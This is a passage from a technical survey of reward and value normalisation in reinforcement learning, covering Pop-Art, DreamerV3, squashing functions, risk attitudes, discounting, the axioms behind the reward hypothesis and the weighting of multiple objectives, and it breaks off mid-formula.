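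Updating the statistics with the new target before changing the network also limits the damage a single huge target can do. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the normalised target lies within √((1 − β)/β) of zero, whatever the data. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100.

When targets double, the errors double, and so do the last layer's weights once they have adapted. Updates to the earlier layers are proportional to both, so they become four times as large. Pop-Art has the same effect as dividing those updates by σ² and leaving the last layer free to match the scale of the targets.

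A small experiment tested the parts of the method separately. A network had to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 and output their value, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, these outliers made the best learning rate so small that the network hardly improved between them. Normalising the targets without the correction allowed a learning rate ten times as large, but every outlier made the predictions for ordinary numbers worse. The full method produced much lower errors.

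On 57 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared Double DQN, an improved DQN, with unclipped rewards, with clipped rewards, and with Pop-Art instead of clipping. For 95% of the games, typical gradient sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art made it possible to train on the real rewards, but its effect on scores was mixed. It did at least as well as clipping in 32 games, and the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points of a normalised score on which 100% is human level. The mean difference was 34 points because scores rose dramatically in some games, such as Centipede and Gopher. In others, such as Video Pinball, they fell sharply.

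### Return-based scaling

Pop-Art has settings to tune and has to change the network's last layer. Schaul and colleagues wanted a simpler method that divides the errors by a single number, σ. The standard deviation of the rewards doesn't work as σ because it ignores the discount factor and any constant added to the rewards. The standard deviation of the returns doesn't work either, because it ignores their order and so treats a sequence that rises smoothly the same as one that jumps around.

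Their formula starts from the error itself, which they rewrite as

δ = R + γV′ − V = R + γ(V′ − V) − (1 − γ)V,

where V and V′ are the predictions for the current and next state. Early in training, the three parts vary more or less independently, so their variances add up. Schaul and colleagues then replace the predictions, which aren't reliable yet, with observed returns G, and drop the smaller terms. What remains is

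σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E[G²].

γ is normally a constant, but here it is set to 0 at the last step of an episode because nothing follows. γ therefore has a variance, which the second term uses to allow for the jump in value when an episode ends.

If every episode lasts 100 steps with a reward of 1 at each step, and γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0, so one can't divide by it. Dividing by the horizon would mean dividing by 100. The formula gives σ of about 4.1, which comes entirely from the second term, because the return drops to zero when the episode ends.

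The method had little effect on an agent that learned a single value for each action, probably because the Adam optimiser already handled the differences in scale. It helped when one network had to learn ten values at once, for five discount factors from 0 to 1, each with clipped and unclipped rewards. Without scaling, losses typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors, and the agent did barely better than one with a single output. With scaling, it did far better on every overall measure across the 57 games, although Schaul and colleagues ran each game only once.

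Pop-Art did almost as well in this setting, apart from a much lower median score. It follows recent data closely, which was a weakness in Asterix. The game's score counter has six digits, so the score goes back to zero when an agent reaches a million points, and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's scale jumped each time, and performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling, which uses statistics from the whole of training, remained stable.

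### Squashing large values

The methods above multiply and shift. Another approach bends the scale, so that large numbers shrink more than small ones. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, wanted to reduce the variance of the targets, as clipping does, without making the agent blind to large rewards. They used the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01.

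The function turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. The small term εz keeps the curve from becoming too flat, so the inverse doesn't magnify errors without limit.

One can't simply squash the rewards and add them up, because the sum of two square roots isn't the square root of the sum. Pohlen and colleagues therefore squash the values and use a transformed update. The target for a state is

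h(r + γh⁻¹(Q′)),

where Q′ is the network's squashed prediction for the best action in the next state. The program converts the prediction back to ordinary units, discounts it, adds the reward, and squashes the result. For example, a prediction of 10.05 corresponds to a value of 100. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 10, the new value is 109, and the target is 10.58.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that this squashing leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic environment, but the guarantee can fail in a random one. With the same settings for every game, their agent beat an average human in 40 of 42 Atari games, a strong result in 2018. The agent also learned from human demonstrations and had an extra term to stabilise training, so the result doesn't show how much the squashing contributed.

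### DreamerV3

Many policy-gradient programs standardise returns or advantages with running statistics:

Ĝ = (G − μ)/(σ + small constant).

Standardising a return G subtracts the mean return μ and divides by the standard deviation σ plus a small constant. If every return becomes cG + b, with c positive, the mean becomes cμ + b and the standard deviation becomes cσ, so c and b cancel, apart from the effect of the small constant. The policy updates therefore don't depend on the scale or offset of the returns. GRPO applies the same formula within a group of responses to one prompt.

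Standardisation has two known weaknesses. First, running statistics lag behind when the distribution of rewards changes during training. *K-Score* (2026) proposes replacing them with a Kalman filter, which treats each observed return as a noisy measurement of an underlying signal. Second, when an agent has found almost no rewards, its returns are nearly all zero and their standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it turns small prediction errors into large training signals.

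Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, designed DreamerV3 to avoid this. It is an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, and they wanted it to work on many tasks without adjustment. Its policy maximises returns plus a small entropy bonus, and keeping that bonus fixed across tasks requires returns on a common scale. DreamerV3 computes the spread

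S = 95th percentile of returns − 5th percentile of returns,

smooths it over time, and divides each advantage by whichever is larger, S or 1. Percentiles keep a few extreme episodes from determining the scale.

Because of the floor of 1, DreamerV3 shrinks large returns but never magnifies small ones. If returns spread over 400 points, an advantage of 40 becomes 0.1. If the agent has found no rewards and its estimated returns spread over only 0.01, mostly noise, full normalisation would multiply that noise by 100. DreamerV3 does not scale it up, and the entropy bonus keeps the agent exploring. But DreamerV3 also does not scale up real returns that spread over only 0.01, so in such a task the entropy bonus has 100 times as much influence as it would under full normalisation.

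For predicting values and rewards, DreamerV3 uses a stronger squashing function than Pohlen and colleagues did, the symmetric logarithm:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

The symlog function turns 100 into 4.6 and a million into 13.8, works for negative numbers, and hardly changes numbers close to zero. Hafner and colleagues chose it because a squared loss on large targets can make training diverge, and normalising with running statistics makes the targets shift during training.

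DreamerV3 used one set of settings on more than 150 tasks and beat specialised algorithms in many of them. When techniques were removed one at a time on 14 tasks, the part that trains the world model mattered most, followed by the normalisation of returns. Each technique was essential in some of the tasks and made little difference in others.

### Values as probabilities over bins

DreamerV3 predicts a value by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of bins, each of which stands for a number, and averaging those numbers weighted by their probabilities. During training, it splits each target between the two nearest bins. For example, if those bins are at 0 and 1, a target of 0.35 becomes 65% on 0 and 35% on 1, which averages to exactly 0.35.

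The advantage is that the size of an update depends only on how wrong the probabilities are. Moving 10% of the probability from one bin to the next requires the same change in the network's output whether the bins stand for 1 and 2 or for 1 million and 2 million. The disadvantage is that someone still has to choose the range the bins cover, and a program treats any target beyond the last bin as if it were at that bin.

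Squashing values before binning them makes the choice of bin range less critical. DreamerV3's bins run from −20 to 20 on the symlog scale, which covers values up to about 485 million before squashing. Disco103, a learning rule discovered by another learning algorithm, squashes values with a version of the square-root function and uses 601 bins from −300 to 300, which covers values up to about 58,700.

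### Comparisons between methods

Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and tested them on the 57 Atari games and on 35 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. They used three runs per Atari game and five per control task. The outcome depended on whether the rewards already had a reasonable scale:

- On Atari with clipped rewards, PPO scored about the same with and without the techniques.
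- On Atari with unclipped rewards, the techniques recovered most of what PPO lost without clipping. The symmetric logarithm helped by far the most.
- On the control tasks, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, they made PPO slightly worse.

Sullivan and colleagues found that the bins generally did more harm than good, even with the symmetric logarithm. Without the logarithm, the choice of range had a large effect. DreamerV3's success with bins therefore doesn't carry over to every algorithm, and plain clipping remained hard to beat.

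Later work reports similar problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusts a setting of an evolutionary algorithm while the algorithm searches for a string of n ones. Dividing the rewards by n, to offset their growth with n, gave very promising results for strings of length 50 and 100 but gradually worse results for longer strings. It also helped an agent that learns action values much more than it helped PPO.

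*ARROW* (2026) trains a single policy on several Atari games, where the games with the highest returns would otherwise dominate the updates. An automatic non-linear rescaling of advantages hurt performance on individual games, so the final version instead multiplies each game's rewards by a fixed number, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. These numbers come from earlier training on each game alone, so this method works only if the range can be measured beforehand.

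In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (September 2026), Luo (2026) tested the effect of reward scale alone in Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all the rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000, which doesn't change the best way to play, and trained an actor-critic (a policy and a network that predicts values) with and without Pop-Art. Each condition had 12 runs. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

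| Rewards multiplied by | Plain actor-critic | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art fully corrected the agent's problems with large rewards, but slightly reduced performance when the scale was already right. It did not help with small rewards, and two common features of implementations could explain why. Many set a lower limit on σ for numerical reasons, which stops them from magnifying very small targets. Many also have a fixed entropy bonus, which can outweigh tiny advantages in the policy's update even when the value network has learned well.

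Disco103 scored at least 0.8 at every reward scale from 0.001 to 1,000. It carries a memory from one update to the next. When Luo kept resetting this memory to zero, Disco103 succeeded only at scales of 1 and above, so the memory let it learn from small rewards. The result at 0.001 is less secure than the others, because the score was 0.83 at first but 0.68 in another 12 runs, and it fell to 0.14 in a longer version of the game.

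The damage from a wrong reward scale also depends on the game. Luo trained the plain actor-critic on small versions of two Atari games, with rewards multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. In Breakout, it kept at least 77% of its normal performance at every scale. In Freeway, it kept less than 1% when rewards were multiplied by 0.1 or 0.01, and about 70% when they were multiplied by 100.

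## Does a normalised value still express what the designer meant?

A rescaling that helps an agent learn may also change its task. Whether it does depends on what the designer needs the numbers to preserve:

- The *order of policies*. In a given environment, a policy that was better than another should still be better.
- The *order of gambles*. The same should hold for any two random mixtures of outcomes, including ones this environment doesn't offer.
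- The *size of the stakes*. A single event, such as an injury, should count for as much as the designer intended compared with everything else.

Suppose an agent can either take a certain return of 9 or toss a coin for a return of 24 or 0. The table gives each option's average in the original units and after three kinds of rescaling.

| | Certain 9 | Even chance of 24 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original return | 9 | 12 |
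| Divided by 24 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Square-root squashing | 2.16 | 2.0 |
| Clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Dividing every return by the same positive number keeps both orders, because it divides every average by that number too. Squashing keeps 24 above 9 and 9 above 0, so an agent choosing between guaranteed outcomes would choose as before. However, squashing reverses the choice in the table. Clipping also reverses that choice, and it makes 9 and 24 equal.

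Linear rescaling can still hide the stakes. If a designer rescales the returns of two card games to between 0 and 1, a game for pennies has the same range as a game for the players' life savings. This makes no difference within either game, but it matters when someone compares or adds values from the two games.

### How much one event can count

A limit on each reward also limits the penalty for any single event. Suppose the warehouse robot's rewards lie between −1 and 1, an ordinary step gets 0, and an injury gets −1. The robot can open a permanent short cut by crashing through a barrier and injuring someone. The short cut then adds 0.02 to every reward from then on. At γ = 0.99 this gain is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which outweighs the −1 for the injury, so the best policy is to crash.

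Multiplying the values by 1 − γ turns the loss into 0.01 and the gain into 0.02, and the robot still crashes, so normalising the value does not cause the problem. A reward of −1 means the worst thing that can happen in one step, although it looks like the worst thing that can happen at all. A permanent gain of more than (1 − γ)L per step outweighs a single loss of L. For a loss of 1, that threshold is 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ to give future rewards more weight therefore also makes each single event count for less against lasting gains.

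If the injury should outweigh any gain in delivery, the designer can widen the reward range. When all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can collect at most 100 from them, so a penalty of just over 100 is enough. But if the designer then rescales all rewards to between 0 and 1, the other rewards all fall between about 0.99 and 1, and the agent may struggle to learn from such small differences. Clipping the rewards at −1 would undo the change.

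The alternative is an absorbing bad state, which the agent can never leave. After an injury, the robot gets −1 at every step forever, whatever it does. The discounted total is −100, although each reward stays within the original range. In practice, a program can end the episode and assign −100 to the ending. But all actions after an injury are then equally good, so the robot has no reason to stop and call for help.

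In a mild version of this, most Atari researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, even if the game would continue, according to Pohlen and colleagues. Everything after that point has a value of zero, which makes the agent avoid risks.

Neither remedy makes an injury outweigh everything else when outcomes are uncertain. If the penalty for an injury is 100, a 1% risk of one lowers the expected reward by only 1, so a gain of 2 is again enough to justify the risk. A larger penalty lowers the risk that the robot will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

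### Attitudes to risk

The squashed values in the table come from the square-root function used by Pohlen and colleagues, without its small linear term. Including that term wouldn't change how the options rank. When an outcome is random, their network learns the average of the squashed values. For the coin toss that average is 2.0, which corresponds to a return of 8, so the agent prefers the certain 9 even though the coin toss returns 12 on average.

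The same function that makes an agent cautious about gains makes it seek risk when it faces losses. A guaranteed loss of 9 becomes −2.16, while an even chance of losing 24 or nothing averages −2.0, so the agent prefers the gamble, even though it loses 12 on average instead of 9. An agent can avoid this bias by predicting the probability of each return and converting the returns back to ordinary units before averaging them.

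Some designers, however, want a cautious agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000. Economists explain this with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows, so the second million adds less utility than the first. It would be convenient if a designer could build this caution into the rewards without changing the algorithm.

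Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions depend only on the current state and action, and rank every conceivable run in the same order, then the returns under one are a positive affine transformation of the returns under the other. The theorem covers discount factors of at least 0.5, which includes nearly all in use. Replacing one such reward function with another therefore generally cannot turn the returns into their square root or logarithm.

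In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives the highest average total, 1.5. Choosing the opposite of what it received gives a total of exactly 1 every time. A designer who dislikes variation enough would prefer the second policy. But to follow it, the agent has to remember what it received, and a reward that doesn't depend on the past can't favour 0 only when the agent first received 1.

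The solution is to include the past in the state. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always define the reward for a step as the change in the utility of the whole history. Under square-root squashing, going from a total of 0 to 9 would then earn 2.16, and going from 9 to 24 would earn another 1.84. These rewards add up to the squashed total, so an ordinary agent that maximises their undiscounted sum is cautious in the intended way. The cost is that it has to learn separately what to do at each running total. (In some environments the state already determines the past, but a designer would need to know that in advance.)

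Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that it matters whether the designer applies the utility function before or after averaging. Squashing each outcome and then averaging gives 2.0 for the coin toss, less than the 2.16 for the certain 9. Averaging the coin toss first gives 12, which squashes to 2.61, so the coin toss scores higher. Squashing first suits someone who cares about each run, while averaging first suits someone who cares only about the average over many runs.

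Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a mining company that has promised its customers a fixed amount. Riskier digging may produce much more, but if it fails, the company pays a penalty and its reputation suffers. The value of one more tonne then depends on whether the total has reached the promised amount. Nobody knows what the damage to the company's reputation would cost, so the researchers propose training policies for several estimates and letting the managers choose among them.

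### What changed when clipping was removed

Clipping can change which option an agent prefers even when nothing is random. Two rewards of 1 beat a single reward of 100, because the clipped totals are 2 and 1. Pohlen and colleagues imagine a game of Bowling with a single throw, scored by the number of pins that fall. With clipped rewards, knocking down one pin earns the same reward as knocking down all ten.

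Van Hasselt and colleagues saw such differences when they replaced reward clipping with Pop-Art. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the one trained on clipped rewards.

In Time Pilot, the agent trained on real rewards had a lower final score than the agent trained on clipped rewards. It quickly shot down the mothership, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent used a safer strategy, ignoring the mothership and shooting at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor partly explains the difference. At γ = 0.99 both agents looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead, while the final score counts the whole game. Clipping apparently compensated for some of this short-sightedness.

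### Total and discounted return

Designers often care about the total, such as the final score of a game, but train the agent to maximise a discounted return. The two can differ widely. Suppose that skipping maintenance today gives a robot 0.02 more reward at each of the next 500 steps, and then causes an unavoidable accident with a penalty of 100. In total the robot gains 10 and loses 100. At γ = 0.99, however, the discounted gains add up to 2.0 and the discounted penalty is only 0.66, so skipping maintenance is the better policy. At γ = 0.999 the figures are 7.9 and 60.6, so doing the maintenance is better.

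Raising γ works here, but it can fail when an agent can return to earlier states. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen et al., 2024) gives an example with two states. Moving from state 1 to state 2 gives a reward of −1. From state 2, the agent can either leave both states for good, with another reward of −1, or return to state 1, with a reward of γ.

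| Starting from room 1 | Total return | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Leave through room 2 | −2 | −1 − γ |
| Go back and forth for ever | falls without limit | −1 |

Each lap loses a little reward, so the undiscounted total keeps falling. But discounting shrinks the later losses so much that all the laps together lower the discounted return by only 1. For every γ below 1, maximising the discounted return selects the policy with the worst undiscounted total.

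This example is slightly artificial, because one of the rewards changes with γ. If that reward is fixed at 0.99, an agent with γ = 0.99 still goes back and forth, but one with γ = 0.999 leaves, because going back and forth is worth about −5.5 and leaving about −2.0. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.997. For a loop with fixed rewards like this one, some γ below 1 is high enough to make the agent leave. But the more slowly the loop loses reward, the higher γ has to be, and a designer rarely knows in advance how high that is.

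Yin and colleagues also derive a limit on how much total return an agent can lose by maximising the discounted return. One part of this limit is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible run. If an agent can loop forever, that length is infinite, so the limit is infinite too and provides no guarantee. A very high γ also makes training slower and less stable.

One suggestion is to change the value of the ending from its usual zero. With a final value of 2, the discounted return for leaving at γ = 0.99 rises from −1.99 to −0.03, which is better than the −1 for staying in the loop. The ranking by total return doesn't change, because every run that ends gets the same addition.

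Vamplew and colleagues point out that the designer chooses the discount factor γ, which is not a property of the environment. Two agents with the same rewards but different values of γ may have different best policies. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 because other programs use that value has therefore made a judgement about how much the future matters, perhaps without meaning to.

### Which preferences a reward can express

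Instead of starting with rewards, one can start with the designer's preferences and ask whether any rewards would express them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered part of this question in the 1940s with four axioms about gambles:

- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two gambles, and may consider them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
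- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if one can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the gamble with the higher average utility is always preferred. The utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other rescaling, such as squashing, will change the order of some gambles.

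In reinforcement learning an outcome is a whole history, so its utility still has to be divided into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues show that this requires a fifth axiom, called *temporal γ-indifference*. When the same extra step is added to the start of two histories, A and B, the axiom requires the gap between their utilities to be multiplied by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on what follows it. If γ = 1, someone who faces an equal chance of A and B doesn't mind which of the two comes with the extra step.

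They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and discount factors γ such that

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history).

The rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Adding a constant to every reward is not allowed, because an empty history has a utility of zero. This matches the earlier result that adding a constant can change the best behaviour in tasks that end.

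Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a similar formula from seven axioms. The most important addition is *dynamic consistency*, which requires a plan that is better than another before the agent acts to remain better just afterwards. The utilities before and after the action then rank the same gambles in the same order, so one set must be a positive affine transformation of the other. The transformation's constant term is the reward for the action, and its multiplier is the discount factor.

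This argument doesn't show that the discount factor must be the same for every action. Pitis illustrates this with a walker who must follow a cliff for ever, on one of three paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. The walker can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns plausible values to plans that include jumps, then looks for rewards that reproduce the values of the best plans. At γ = 0.9, those rewards make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal happens for every fixed γ below 1.

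Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, there are rewards under which the best policy and its value are correct, but worse policies may be ranked in the wrong order. An agent that doesn't find the best policy and has to choose between the high path and the middle one will choose the wrong one.

Under the independence axiom, a coin toss between two equally good actions is no better than either action, so an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, appears irrational. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

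### Is a single reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to use tools, persuade people to help, and learn how tides move pebbles. They also state that a single reward can represent combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and regard methods designed for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases.

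Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They accept that one reward could produce some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others, but they compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They also argue that separate rewards make an agent easier to correct, because an agent that has learned about each objective can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while one that has seen only the combined reward has no basis for doing so.

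These arguments partly concern different questions. The pebble example is about how capable an agent might become, and it could be right even if the agent does nothing its designer wanted. The axioms concern whether a reward can express what the designer wants, and we can check where particular goals violate them.

Giving safety absolute priority over delivery breaks continuity, because if no gain in delivery can justify any additional risk of injury, no mixture of a very good and a very bad outcome is exactly as good as a middling one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study agents that compare safety first and use delivery only to break ties, which takes two rewards instead of one. They show that the best policies for such agents keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies. But few designers would want absolute priority, since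 the robot would never move if standing still were even slightly safer.

Limits on averages are more common, and they violate independence. This warehouse example is adapted from Bowling and colleagues. A careless shift scores 1 for delivery and −1 for safety, and an idle shift scores 0 for delivery and 1 for safety. The designer wants as much delivery as possible, provided average safety is at least 0. An even chance of a careless or an idle shift averages 0 for safety, which meets the limit. A certain careless shift doesn't, so the designer prefers the even chance. If a coin toss decides beforehand whether the robot has to stay idle anyway, the even chance averages 0.25 for delivery and 0.5 for safety, while the careless plan averages 0.5 for delivery and 0 for safety. Both plans now meet the limit, so the designer prefers the careless one, although the coin toss affected both plans equally.

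One can conclude either that such a goal is incoherent or that the independence axiom is too strict. Safety rules and budgets often limit an average, and it would be odd to call everyone who sets such a limit irrational. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, but don't take a side.

Silver and colleagues are right about attitudes to risk if the state records enough of the past for the reward to take into account; otherwise, Skalse and Abate are right. But recording the past isn't enough for every instruction. Skalse and Abate also consider "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. In any one environment, some reward expresses this, but the designer first has to work out which states the agent can return from. No single reward expresses it in every environment.

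In complex tasks the agent rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well. Defenders could still argue that a reward only has to produce the right behaviour, and Skalse and Abate agree that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy the best. But a designer who already knew the right action in every state would hardly need reinforcement learning. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has far less to do with what they can express than with how useful they are for computation.

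Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their values on several objectives. They prove that if a single ordinary reward gives the same ranking as such a rule, then a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. Except in trivial cases, a single ordinary reward therefore cannot express maximising whichever objective is doing worst, counting how many targets the agent meets, or maximising delivery once safety has reached a threshold. A designer who combines objectives into one such reward can choose only how to weight them.

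## What decides how much each objective counts in a weighted sum?

The designer of the warehouse robot gave delivery and safety equal weight. Averaging the raw scores puts the Fast policy first. If the designer first rescales the scores for each objective so that the worst of the three policies gets 0 and the best gets 1, the Careful policy comes first, although the weights are still equal.

| Policy | Delivery, rescaled | Safety, rescaled | Average of raw scores | Average of rescaled scores |
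|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.935 | 0.50 |
| Careful | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.798 | 0.70 |
| Slow | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.50 |

The raw delivery scores span 0.70 and the raw safety scores only 0.03. When each has a weight of one half, the choice of policy can change the average by up to 0.35 through delivery but only 0.015 through safety. Rescaling makes both ranges the same length.

### Normalisation as reweighting

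If m is the lowest value of a score x and d is its range, the weighted sum of the rescaled scores becomes

w₁(x₁ − m₁)/d₁ + w₂(x₂ − m₂)/d₂ = (w₁/d₁)x₁ + (w₂/d₂)x₂ − constant.

The constant doesn't affect which policy scores highest, and the rest is a weighted sum of the raw scores with new weights. Dividing a component by d has the same effect as dividing its weight by d, so the choice of d sets the exchange rate between objectives. On the raw scores, a gain of 0.01 in safety offsets a loss of 0.01 in delivery. On the rescaled scores, it offsets a loss of about 0.23, because 0.70/0.03 is about 23. Dividing by standard deviations instead gives an exchange rate of about 22 for these three policies.

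A designer can rescale the scores and keep the old exchange rate by multiplying each weight by the range used to divide that objective's score. Equal weights then become about 0.96 for delivery and 0.04 for safety, and Fast ranks first again.

If the ranges come from the available policies, the exchange rate depends on which policies are included. Suppose someone adds a Reckless policy that scores 0.95 for delivery and 0.50 for safety. This widens the safety range from 0.03 to 0.50. With equal weights on the rescaled scores, Fast now gets 0.94 and Careful 0.76, so adding Reckless has reversed their order even though it scores lower than both.

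The same algebra applies to rewards during training. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation σ before adding them up changes the weights from w to w/σ, provided the statistics stay fixed. Dividing every component by the same number avoids this. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, train simulated robots on many reward terms of very different sizes. They divide all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum, because standardising each term separately would erase the terms' relative scale. This preserves the designer's exchange rate between terms, even if it was poorly chosen.

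### An exact optimiser ignores spread

Suppose the agent always finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of the raw scores. Going from Fast to Careful raises safety by 0.025 and lowers delivery by 0.30, so it raises the sum only if safety has more than 12 times the weight of delivery. Going from Careful to Slow raises safety by another 0.005 and lowers delivery by another 0.40, so it raises the sum only if that ratio is above 80. The agent therefore picks Fast when the ratio is below 12, Careful when it is between 12 and 80, and Slow when it is above 80.

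The result depends only on the exchange rate and the available trade-offs. Adding Reckless to the list changes nothing as long as the weights on the raw scores stay fixed. Large variation in safety between shifts doesn't matter either, because the optimiser compares averages. Behaviour changes only when the ratio of the weights crosses a threshold, so it doesn't change in proportion to them. Doubling the ratio from 20 to 40 has no effect, while raising it from 11 to 13 reduces deliveries by a third.

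For such an agent, a component with a small range may rightly have little influence. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the prices per kilo. If every plan yields nearly the same amount of one mineral, that mineral should hardly affect which plan is best, because the choice of plan barely changes the revenue from it. Standardising the quantities would in effect replace the market prices with different ones.

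### Choosing weights with the wrong range in mind

Spread matters to the person who picks the weights, because "equally important" is ambiguous until one knows which differences it compares. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, have studied this problem for decades. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) distinguishes an *importance weight*, which expresses how much an attribute matters compared with the others, from a *swing weight*, which expresses how much it matters to go from the worst value on the scale to the best.

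The robot's designer has given importance weights. To get swing weights, we would ask the designer whether raising safety from 0.97 to 1.00 is worth as much as raising delivery from 0.20 to 0.90. If it is, the designer should put equal weights on the rescaled scores. If the designer meant instead that the whole scale from 0 to 1 matters equally for both objectives, the equal weights should go on the raw scores.

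Monat shows how mixing the two up can lead to a bad purchase. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best of the three on everything except price. Rescaling each attribute to run from 0 to 10 across these three cars turns the $200 difference in price into the full 10 points. The Cavalier then scores 7.0, the Saturn about 4.1 and the Accord 3.0.

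But the buyer may have chosen 0.7 while thinking of prices from, say, $10,000 to $20,000. On that scale, a $200 difference is worth 0.2 points, or 0.14 after weighting. On the original ratings out of 10, the Accord leads the Cavalier by 3 points in performance and 3 in style, which together are worth 0.6 after weighting. So the Accord scores higher even without counting its better fuel economy.

In theory, if an attribute's range shrinks to a tenth, its weight relative to the others should also shrink to a tenth. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjust their weights by less than this. Their results averaged 0.34 on an index, reported by Monat, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount. Fischer (1995) found that how much people adjust depends heavily on how they are asked for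 their weights. The index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated trade-offs between attributes.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Fischer prefers swing and trade-off questions because they come closest to the theory. Monat replies that people naturally think in terms of general importance and are reluctant to change their weights, so the scales should change instead. On Monat's *global scale*, 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best values in the decision-maker's experience or imagination, regardless of which options are available. Fischer objects that the available options may then look almost identical.

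Monat concedes that poor adjustment often doesn't change the final decision. Poor adjustment does the most harm when the options are close together on an attribute with a high weight, as the robot's options are on safety. A reward designer also has a harder task than a car buyer, who can see all the options, because the designer usually sets the weights before training has produced any policies.

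### Learning from noisy samples

Even with the exchange rate the designer wants, an agent has to learn from a limited number of samples, and here spread has a direct effect. Suppose each response gets two independent scores, x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a total T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The variance of the total is w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂². Because the scores are independent, x₁ varies together with the total only through its own term, so their covariance is w₁σ₁². A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

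corr(x₁, T) = w₁σ₁ / √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²).

With equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the two scores' correlations with the total are 1/√26 and 5/√26, or about 0.20 and 0.98. If both scores follow a bell curve, a response that is above average on the second score has a 94% chance of an above-average total, and therefore a positive advantage. For a response that is above average on the first score, the chance is 56%, compared with 50% if the first score had no effect.

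When the scores aren't independent, their covariances enter as well:

corr(xᵢ, T) = [wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)] / (σᵢσ_T),

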